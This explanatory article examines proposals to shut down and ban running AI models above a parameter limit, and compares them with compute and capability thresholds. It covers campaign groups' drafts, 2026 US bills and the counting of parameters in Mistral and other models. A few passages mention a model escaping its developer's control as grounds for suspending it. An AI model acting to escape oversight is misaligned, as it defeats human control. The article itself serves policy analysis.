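# Shutting down and banning the operation of AI models above a parameter limit

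## What would the rule forbid, and who has proposed it?

The proposed law would forbid anyone to run an AI model with more than a set number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. In its full form, it would also require owners to shut down models they trained lawfully before it took effect. No country appears to have enacted such a law. The idea is in papers from a few campaign groups and in one draft treaty of unknown authorship. Some proposals before the US Congress include it without the parameter count. The closest actual event was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models for reasons other than their size, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs recounts in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*.

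### Parameters, training and inference

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a guess at the next one. The calculation consists of multiplying and adding, and its result depends on numbers stored in the model, called parameters. A straight line on graph paper has two parameters, its slope and its height. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. In this field, a model's size means its number of parameters.

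The file or files that hold a model's parameters are called its weights. Stored in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes. The weights of a model with 500 million parameters take up one gigabyte, which fits on a phone. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, even without the help of the company that made it.

Training is the computation that sets the parameters, which begin as random values. The developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual token, adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, and repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligent AI gives an equivalent definition of a training run: "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Inference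 is running the finished model to get outputs, which leaves the parameters unchanged. A training run ends after some weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as anybody uses the model, on as many machines as hold a copy.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of them that went into training it. A rule of thumb connects this total with size:

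training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every token the model reads. Training adds about four more per token to work out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). Running it takes far less computation, about 350 billion operations per token.

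The same formula shows why a limit on FLOP is not a limit on parameters. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train a model of 175 billion parameters on 95 billion tokens, or one of 500 million parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The difference matters here because most of the campaigners who would take existing models out of use have set their limits in FLOP and mention parameters only occasionally.

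### Three duties

A call to "ban large models" can mean a training ban, a retroactive shutdown or an operating ban. For example, a company might have finished a trillion-parameter model in 2025, and a 2027 law might set the limit at 500 billion parameters. A training ban would stop anyone from making another model above the limit but leave the old one in service. A retroactive shutdown would require the company to switch the old one off. An operating ban would prohibit anyone from running a model above the limit, regardless of who trained it or when, including a customer's copy of the old model or a model that a foreign laboratory finishes in 2029.

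A law could order a shutdown without banning operation, which would leave the company free to restart the model the following week. It could instead ban operation but exempt existing models (known as grandfathering), which would let all of today's models keep running. Some campaigners also want the weights destroyed, which prevents a restart if no copy survives elsewhere.

In all three cases, the limit applies to the number of parameters the model had during training. If it applied to the model as it runs, an owner could delete parameters from a finished model until it was just below the limit and keep running it, often with only a modest loss of quality. The drawback of using the training count is that an inspector needs to know the model's history, since the file alone may no longer show how large the model once was.

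### The Campaign for AI Safety and an unsigned treaty

The proposals go back to an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, published in TIME on 29 March 2023. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under the conditions of the time would kill everyone on Earth, and he thought the six-month pause in training that others were asking for was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train and run large models) and to cap training compute, with no exception for militaries, lowering the cap over the years as training methods improved. He did not propose a parameter limit or a ban on running existing models as such, although closing the clusters would have stopped much inference as well as training.

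A month later the Campaign for AI Safety, a small Australian association, set out to turn Yudkowsky's article into a legal text. *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), published on 28 April, offered a first prize of 4,000 Australian dollars for a draft of at most ten pages. It added a parameter limit, which the article lacked. The treaty was to prohibit the training of machine-learning models, "or combinations of models", with more than 500 million parameters. Combinations were presumably included to stop developers from splitting one large system into several small ones. Entrants also had to provide for the closure of large chip clusters, a ban on quantum computers in AI work, national laws making it a crime to develop human-level or superhuman AI, an international body to oversee the treaty, and a term that would run until everyone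 agreed it was safe to resume.

The Campaign gave no reason for the figure of 500 million, which is very low. The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has three times as many parameters. The Campaign did give a reason for the treaty as a whole. In a sponsored notice that June on Above the Law (2023), a website for American lawyers, it argued that humanity's continued existence depended on appropriate laws and international treaties.

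As written, the brief contains a ban on training but not on operating. An existing model could no longer have run in the large data centres, but its owner could lawfully have run it anywhere else.

One draft treaty goes further. It follows the brief point by point, and its Article 4 adds a ban on the "deployment or use" of models above the limit. Unless a treaty exempts older models, a ban on use covers existing models as well as new ones, so this wording would both require a retroactive shutdown and ban future operation. The draft is the clearest text of the full rule found so far, but it also has the least standing. It is unsigned, and the only known copy is on a document-sharing site. Because it matches the brief so closely, it is most likely one of the 43 entries in the Campaign for AI Safety's competition. When the Campaign announced the results, it invited the public to read the submissions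 on its website, with copyright waived, so anyone could have copied one and posted it elsewhere. First prize went to Neil Arven Tiozon, Jayson Corregidor and Anna Czarina Lee, but nothing connects them, or any other named entrant, with the unsigned draft. There is no sign that the Campaign or any government adopted it.

The Campaign for AI Safety later proposed an actual ban on operating models, but only for certain users. In its *Submission* (2023) to a New South Wales parliamentary committee, which was holding an inquiry into AI in October 2023, the Campaign asked the state to prohibit the use of "overly powerful" AI in government administration, public services and critical infrastructure. The ban would start with models trained on more than 10^23 FLOP. The responsible minister could ban further technologies as dangers came to light, because better algorithms might one day produce powerful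 models from less computation. The Campaign mainly worried that the state might lose control of dams, electricity or air traffic if a system malfunctioned and its makers could not explain its decisions.

The numbers in this submission are hard to reconcile. The Campaign described 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute used to train the original GPT-3, but by the rule of thumb above, GPT-3 took about three times that much and so would be banned. In the preceding paragraph of the submission, the Campaign had proposed that the government use nothing more capable than "GPT-3 or GPT-4 series" models, yet GPT-4 took about a hundred times the limit, if the usual estimate of 10^25 FLOP is right. The Campaign also assured the committee that the ban would not disrupt any business because OpenAI's most-used products were below the threshold. This is hard to believe, since OpenAI had built those products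 on GPT-3 and its successors.

In its submission, the Campaign called the AI capabilities of late 2023 "optimal", with large benefits and manageable risks. It asked New South Wales to prohibit the development of anything stronger, but clearly did not want all AI shut down. The submission is the Campaign's last traceable statement on the matter, and is much more cautious than the treaty that its competition may have inspired.

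### Stop AI

The demand to destroy existing models comes from Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco. Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, an older campaign. According to Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, the two bonded over the idea of civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow.

Stop AI asks governments to make companies destroy every existing general-purpose model and never build another. Its proposal is undated but mentions OpenAI's o3 model, so it must be from the very end of 2024 or later. The group counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4. As a first step, it wants any neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its estimate for GPT-4, to be "immediately destroyed". The group argues that no experiment can prove that an AI more intelligent than people will stay safe forever,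 so nobody should build one, whatever good it might do. It also fears mass unemployment and the end of democracy.

Stop AI wants a far lower cap of 10^12 FLOP as a precaution, because it expects better algorithms to make the 10^25 limit obsolete. It wants everything above the cap "slowly phased out" so that infrastructure does not collapse. However, the group would choose collapse over extinction, and it prefers a fast phase-out to a slow one.

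This second figure seems to rest on a confusion between computing speed and total computation. Stop AI compares 10^12 FLOP with Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which ran at 80 teraFLOPS, or 80 trillion operations per second. A training limit counts total operations, and Watson would have performed 10^12 of them in about an eightieth of a second. By the rule of thumb, a network of only one million parameters would reach the cap after training on some 170,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Read literally, the phase-out would therefore cover nearly every neural network now in use, including the specialised tools for which Stop AI says it wants to leave room.

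Stop AI mentions parameters only once, in passing, writing that if the compute cap stops working, regulators will need another measure, "such as weight number limits". It doesn't suggest a number or explain why such a limit would work any better. There is reason to doubt that it would, because an algorithm that gets more ability out of each operation may well get more out of each parameter too.

By January 2026, the statement pinned to Stop AI's Bluesky page called only for a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence. It included no threshold and nothing about destroying existing models. It is unclear whether the group has dropped its older demand or just left it out of a two-sentence summary.

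### PauseAI and the campaigns that would leave existing models alone

PauseAI's proposal includes a parameter limit and, of the proposals with a named author, is the one most easily mistaken for a shutdown rule. In October 2024, PauseAI proposed a treaty that would forbid anyone to train a general AI system "more powerful than GPT-4" unless its safety can be guaranteed (PauseAI, 2024). A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4 in capability. An international agency would also have to approve training runs for models above a lower size limit, which PauseAI suggests setting at one billion parameters.

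All of this concerns training. The agency would also have to approve deployments, but it would judge a model by whether it has dangerous capabilities, regardless of its size. PauseAI does not call for shutting down a model merely because it has more than a trillion parameters.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* explains why the group's proposal tests models by size, compute and capability. Limits on size and compute avoid the need to define "general" AI, since narrow systems such as the image classifiers in self-driving cars tend to be small and so fall outside the limits. The group added capability because better data, better algorithms or cleverer use can make a small model dangerous. It concedes that the capability test is awkward to enforce, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

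That last difficulty applies to training bans. Once a model exists, people can test it, so a government that wanted to shut down dangerous models would have less need to use parameter count as a proxy. Anyone who wants to apply PauseAI's trillion-parameter limit to an operating ban needs another argument for it, for instance that a parameter count is quicker to establish than a capability and harder to dispute.

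PauseAI has revised its proposal more than once. The February 2025 version kept the limits on parameters and compute but swapped the comparison with GPT-4 for a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects (PauseAI, 2025). GPT-4 had scored about the same. By April 2026 PauseAI still wanted a global pause on training, and was also asking that a large enough coalition of countries be able to veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one (PauseAI, 2026). The trillion-parameter figure is documented only up to the February 2025 version.

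Protesters' demands likewise concern new models. At a Pause AI UK march in London, held after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, one protester told a reporter that he wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Stop the AI Race, the movement around the activist Michaël Trazzi, says more explicitly that existing systems could stay in use and only the training of larger ones would pause, according to the Hindustan Times's *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

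### The proposals of 2026 in Congress

Unlike most campaigners' proposals, the American proposals of 2026 include the power to stop a model that already exists. That power would depend on what the model can do or the harm it threatens. No known bill or draft would shut models down by size.

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and have that agency "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The agency could also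 order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or "rendered inoperative" (Tom's Guide, 2026, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The bill is in committee. When Sanders announced it on 3 September, he argued that the heads of the AI companies themselves admit that they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

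How many existing models this would reach depends on the definition. The two sponsors define superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers on the subject would call that human-level AI and keep the word superintelligence for something well beyond it. A strict regulator might find that a model already on sale meets the definition, and its owner would then have to shut it down regardless of its parameter count.

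Other drafts are narrower and keep to emergencies or proven danger:

- A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's stated purpose is to prevent "catastrophic harm".
- Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The same draft would override state AI laws.
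- Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. Under it a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

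Under Anthropic's draft, a model of ten trillion parameters could run indefinitely if it threatened nobody, while one of 400 million could be shut down within days if it helped someone make a biological weapon. The 500-million-parameter limit in the unsigned treaty would ban the larger model and allow the smaller one.

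## Which models would a parameter limit catch?

A law with a parameter limit must specify how to count parameters, because the method can determine whether a model is covered. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, is over a limit of one trillion parameters by one way of counting and far under it by another. With a clear rule, outsiders could list the open-weight models above the limit, since anyone can download the weights, but they could not list the best-known commercial models, whose makers keep the sizes secret. The evidence that the models above a limit are the dangerous ones is weak.

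### Total and active parameters

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model processes each token. It has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses four of them plus one shared expert at each step, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that Mistral's technical documentation lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones. The model card published with the weights lists about 52 billion active parameters.

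The choice of experts changes from token to token, so the computer has to keep all 1.05 trillion parameters available, and a long answer may use most of them. This is a good reason for a limit to count total parameters. The active count measures the work done per token, which matters for speed and electricity. A limit on active parameters would allow enormous models as long as each token passed through only a small part of them, and many developers already build large models this way.

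Active parameter counts also vary more between sources than totals do. For the smaller Mistral Small 4, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* gives 6 billion active parameters and NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) gives 6.5 billion. A page of personal notes, also titled *Mistral Small 4*, gives 8 billion including the embedding and output layers (the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back). All three give a total of 119 billion.

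### Compressed copies, add-ons and derivative models

Compression usually means storing each parameter with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but leaves the number of parameters unchanged. At two bytes per parameter, Large 4 would take up 2.1 terabytes. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports a four-bit version of about 610 gigabytes, two-bit versions of 302 to 378 gigabytes and a one-bit version of 233 gigabytes. An inspector who assumed two bytes per parameter would mistake the smallest file for a model with about 117 billion parameters. A legal definition should therefore count parameters, not file size. No public test shows how much ability the most compressed copies have lost, so this rule might treat a badly damaged copy like the original.

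Many models also have attached parts that add parameters. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, combines a language model of 673 billion parameters with a 2.5-billion-parameter vision encoder, which processes images (NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*). Users can also add adapters, small sets of extra parameters that specialise a model for a task. Such additions hardly matter for a model this large, but a two-million-parameter adapter would push a model of 499 million parameters over a limit of 500 million. The simplest rule is to count the parameters in every part that helps produce the output.

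The phrase "combinations of models" in the Campaign for AI Safety's treaty brief is harder to apply. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* includes instructions for running the model with a small "draft" model, which proposes three tokens at a time for the large one to check. The two models produce a single text, so it makes sense to add their sizes. But a phone assistant might use one model to recognise speech, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. If each has 200 million parameters, their total of 600 million exceeds a 500-million limit, even though each model is well below it. A law could add up the parameters only of models that work on the same token. That would exempt the assistant, but it would also exempt a developer who divided one system into several specialised models and passed text between them.

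The reason to apply the limit to a model's size during training is that developers could otherwise get under it by pruning, or deleting parameters from the finished model. Large 4 is 5 percent over a trillion parameters. If its experts hold nearly all of those parameters, as is usual in this design, deleting seven of the 128 experts would bring it below a trillion.

A fine-tuned copy (one that somebody has trained further on new material) normally has as many parameters as the original, so the limit covers both. A distilled model is a separate, smaller network trained on a large model's outputs, so it can fall below the limit. To catch it, a law would have to cover derivative models explicitly, and regulators would have to prove where the training text came from. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology,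 California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and otherwise as a derivative of the original. That rule dealt with further training and would not have settled the status of a distilled model.

### Models at the boundary

Inconsistent wording can leave a gap between an operating ban and a retroactive shutdown. Suppose one clause forbids anyone to run a model with "one trillion parameters or more", while another orders owners to shut down models "above one trillion". The owner of a model with exactly one trillion parameters would have to stop running it, but could ignore anything else the shutdown clause required, such as a deadline, an inspection or the deletion of the weights. Using "or more" in both clauses closes the gap.

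The law would have to go by a model's exact parameter count rather than the rounded figure in its name. The exact count is rarely a round number, because it comes from multiplying the dimensions of many layers. Meta, for example, released both Llama 2 and Llama 3 in a version it called 70B. The Llama 2 version has about 69.0 billion parameters and the Llama 3 version about 70.6 billion, so a limit of 70 billion would catch only the Llama 3 version.

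### From parameters to training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute needs a small change for a mixture of experts, since parameters that sit idle for a token do no work on it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In an ordinary "dense" model, all parameters are active, so the formula is the same as before. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, it gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This matches an example in the European Commission's guidelines, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

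Mistral has not said how many tokens it used for Large 4. On an assumed 20 trillion, the estimate is:

6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that Meta released in 2024 and trained, by its own account, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Large 4 is 2.6 times the size of the Llama model but took less than a sixth of the compute. A limit of 10^12 parameters catches Large 4 but not the Llama model, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP does the reverse. PauseAI treated the two limits as roughly equivalent when it listed both as signs of a model more powerful than GPT-4, but they give contradictory results for models like these.

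The Llama figure is fairly reliable, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* also places that model at 10^25 FLOP or more. The Large 4 figure assumes 20 trillion training tokens. With 34 trillion, Large 4 would also reach 10^25 FLOP, and there is some reason to think it might have. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed, the cluster would pass 10^25 in about a month. Lautier reports that Mistral also added three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) after the preview, which the 20 trillion tokens don't include. Large 4's parameter count is public but its training compute is a guess, which is a point in favour of parameter limits.

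### What three limits would catch in 2026

Mistral is a convenient test case because it makes open-weight models in many sizes and publishes their parameter counts. The figures below come from the pages already named, from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) for the three smallest models, and from NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*.

| Model | Total parameters | Over 500 million? | Over 70 billion? | Over 10^12? |
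|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | yes | no | no |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | yes | no | no |
| Ministral 14B | 14 billion | yes | no | no |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | yes | yes | yes |

A limit of 500 million parameters would ban Mistral's whole range, including models meant for laptops. Very few chat models are small enough to be allowed under that limit; Google's Gemma 3 270M, from 2025, is one. A limit of 70 billion would fall in the middle of the range and ban a model that Mistral calls "small". If the law counted only active parameters, the 70-billion limit would not cover Small 4, Large 3 or Large 4.

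A limit of 10^12 catches only Large 4 in this range, but outside it the limit could also catch recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see online. These systems store a row of parameters for every user and item, and in 2021 Meta's engineers described training them with up to 12 trillion parameters. A law limiting the size of "AI models" would cover them unless it applied only to language models or general-purpose AI.

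OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no parameter count for any of their current closed flagship models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or a partner's. The last flagship model for which OpenAI published a count was GPT-3. All of the current models surely have more than 500 million parameters and almost certainly more than 70 billion, but there are only rumours about which exceed a trillion. A regulator enforcing a trillion-parameter limit would first have to compel the companies to disclose their models' sizes.

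### Does size track danger?

Among models of the same generation, built in the same way, a larger one usually does better. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as its parameters, training data and compute grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws. Some abilities also appear rather suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early, small models in GPT-3's development could hardly add or multiply, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. A regulator might reasonably worry more about the largest model of a given year than about one a hundredth of its size.

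The relationship breaks down across models from different years. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025 tracked the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that PauseAI once used in its definition. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, about 142 times fewer. Phi-3-mini has the same size and token count as the European Commission's example above, so it took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. PaLM, trained on 780 billion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10^24 by the formula, or 34 times as much. In this one comparison, the parameters needed for a given score fell by a factor about four times as large as the compute did. This suggests that parameter limits would stop working before compute limits, whereas Stop AI suggests that regulators might turn to parameter limits once compute limits stop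 working.

An exam score is a narrow test, and developers can raise it by training on exam-like text. Small models also hold fewer facts. But the trend shows up more widely. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) estimates from a large set of open-weight models that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark performance halves about every three and a half months. If that continued for three years, a one-billion-parameter model could do what now takes a trillion parameters. The trend probably cannot last that long, because a billion parameters can hold only so much, but even a few more halvings would make a fixed limit badly out of date.

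Distillation speeds this up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples, it solved only 47 percent. A limit of 70 billion parameters would have banned R1 but allowed the smaller model. However, a ban early enough to prevent R1 from being built would also have prevented the smaller model from being trained on its output.

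A parameter limit would miss some dangerous systems because they are small. Researchers set MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute to train than a leading language model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives both cases as a warning about compute limits, and the warning applies equally to parameter limits.

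### The forum debate

*Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, a forum post, proposed a limit of "a couple hundred billion parameters". Its author argued that an AI with an IQ of 150 could do almost every human task flawlessly, except perhaps scientific research, so larger models would add little. Software packages such as PyTorch, which developers use to build and run models, would enforce the cap.

Commenters were not persuaded, and one suggested limiting the size of the chips on sale instead. The author replied that a limit on chip memory would be easier to enforce and much better than nothing, but would get in the way of people training simple models and would not really cap model size. Another commenter disputed the claim about diminishing returns, arguing that raising a model's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent might prevent many industrial accidents or road crashes, and that companies could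 then say, with some justification, that the cap was killing people. The commenter added that nobody knows how capable a model of a given size can become, and that the earliest models are unlikely to be within a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency. The author agreed that these were good points and replied only that getting a cap adopted would still be easier than solving AI safety.

That answer does not address the point about efficiency, which small models since then have largely borne out. The commenter also objected that a user could get around a software cap by loading a model a few layers at a time, so that no running piece exceeds the limit. That would defeat a check inside PyTorch, but a law that limits the whole network's parameter count would still apply. The commenter also expected a cap to push developers towards systems that do not depend on parameter counts. An early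 example is RETRO, a language model that looks up passages in a huge text database, which DeepMind reported in 2021 performed comparably to GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. A database of ordinary text contains no parameters, so a parameter limit would not apply to it.

### Parameters against compute and capability tests

The best argument for a parameter limit is that anyone who has a model's weights can count them. An inspector who finds a model on a rented server with no paperwork can measure its size with a short program. Its training compute is harder to work out, because the inspector needs to know how many tokens the developer used or get the computing bills. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of the main training stage, while the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training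 data.

This advantage is limited because the rule against pruning depends on the model's size during training, so enforcing it also requires records. A law could reduce this problem by applying the limit to the larger of a model's current and training parameter counts. Inspectors could then tell from the file alone that a model over the limit was covered, and would need training records only for models whose current count was below it.

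*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* details the advantages of using compute as the measure. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and they cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. A parameter limit is easier to avoid, because a developer can spend the same compute training a smaller model on more text. Developers already tend to do this because small models are cheaper to run, and a parameter limit would give them another reason. Early estimation is a large benefit for a training ban but not for an operating ban, which applies to models that already exist.

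Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but they too require an existing model. They are also slow and expensive, different testers get different results, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. Even if a test finds no dangerous ability, one may appear after someone improves the model or finds a better way to prompt it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that such improvements can add as much capability as multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 30. They can all be made without changing the number of parameters.

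The article recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and updating it regularly. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to do some tests. An operating ban based only on size would shut that model down without further examination.

### Parameter counts in existing law

Lawmakers have used parameter counts before, but only to help decide which models deserve attention. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included "at least tens of billions of parameters" in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, a general model that might pose serious security risks. The duty to report to the government depended on training compute, with an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

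Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, which is explanatory and not binding, treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to perform a wide range of tasks. The number of parameters is also the first of the criteria in Annex XIII that the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold is as capable or influential as those above it. If so, the model has "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider but does not by itself take the model off the market.

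The Commission's guidelines (European Commission (2025)) turn the recital into a practical test based on training compute, and an annex explains how to count it. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, is normally a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as the compute typically used for a one-billion-parameter model, but the two measures can give different results. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold, while another with only one billion used 6.5 × 10^23 and is well above it.

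## How does banning the running of a model differ from banning its training?

The compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and in President Biden's revoked order apply to the training of a model. Neither limits inference, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. An operating ban would, but it would be much harder to enforce than a training ban. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and several months, whereas running the finished model takes one or two servers, and the ban would have to hold for as long as anyone had a copy. The argument for an operating ban is that existing models can do harm and can become more capable without further training. Most detailed proposals nevertheless leave existing models running.

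### The arithmetic of Mistral Large 4

If Mistral used 20 trillion training tokens, Large 4 took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can in theory do 990 trillion operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a rate of 38 to 43 percent of the maximum for the training of Llama 3.1, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 2,000 chips would need nearly three months:

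5.9 × 10^24 ÷ (2,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 7.4 million seconds ≈ 85 days

The true figure is probably higher. Yeniçağ's *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor* reports that training took two months. If each of Mistral's 3,800 newer chips performed 10^15 useful operations per second, training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The 2,000 H100s would need more than nine months to do the same amount of computation.

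To run Large 4, an operator mainly needs enough memory for the weights, which take up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A standard AI server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two such servers, or one with eight newer chips that have 180 gigabytes each. The four-bit version takes up about 610 gigabytes and would barely fit in a single H100 server.

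Each token then costs about two operations per active parameter:

2 × 49 billion ≈ 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP

A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a quarter of a second at the rate above. In practice it takes longer, because chips spend even more of their time waiting for data during inference than during training.

Sixteen H100 chips can run Large 4, one of the biggest open-weight models in the world, but they would need about 29 years to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of these chips at around $500,000 in 2025. This draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. That allowance makes sense in a training ban, but it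 would be a large loophole in an operating ban because people could run Large 4 on unmonitored chips.

### Who must obey, and for how long

A training ban applies to the few developers who can assemble a large cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained on more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and some companies had made several of them. An operating ban applies to whoever runs the servers. For a closed model, that means the developer and perhaps a few cloud companies, since a ChatGPT user is not running the model in any useful legal sense. For an open-weight model, it means everyone who has a copy and the hardware to run it.

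Cloud companies could help enforce either ban by checking their customers. Ansari notes that customers who rent a training cluster are large and easy to identify, and they commit to long jobs, whereas requests to run a model arrive in huge numbers, and many come from other programs.

If a training run lasts 85 days, inspectors have that long to find it. If they miss it, the weights exist, and a ban on training alone doesn't stop other people from running them. Scher and colleagues partly address this by presuming that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which no party to the agreement may develop or deploy. A simpler remedy would be an operating ban that covers only models trained unlawfully.

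Inference has no end date, unlike a training run, so inspectors have to keep looking for as long as copies of the model survive. But they can still shut down an illegal server they find a year late, whereas a training run found that late has already finished, and they can only punish whoever ran it. A training ban also gets harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. If that continued, three years from now a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Regulators would have to lower the limit on training computation, and inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters.

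An operating ban would also discourage training, because few companies would spend months and millions of dollars on a model that nobody may run. Training itself involves running the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes answers and the training software scores them. A strict operating ban would therefore stop most large training runs, even if it didn't mention training. It might not deter a government that wanted to have the weights ready in case the ban ended.

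### How visible a breach would be

Two thousand H100s and their servers draw about 2.5 megawatts and need very fast connections to one another for training. Two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars. Ord (2025) adds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers can spread inference over different sites much more easily than training.

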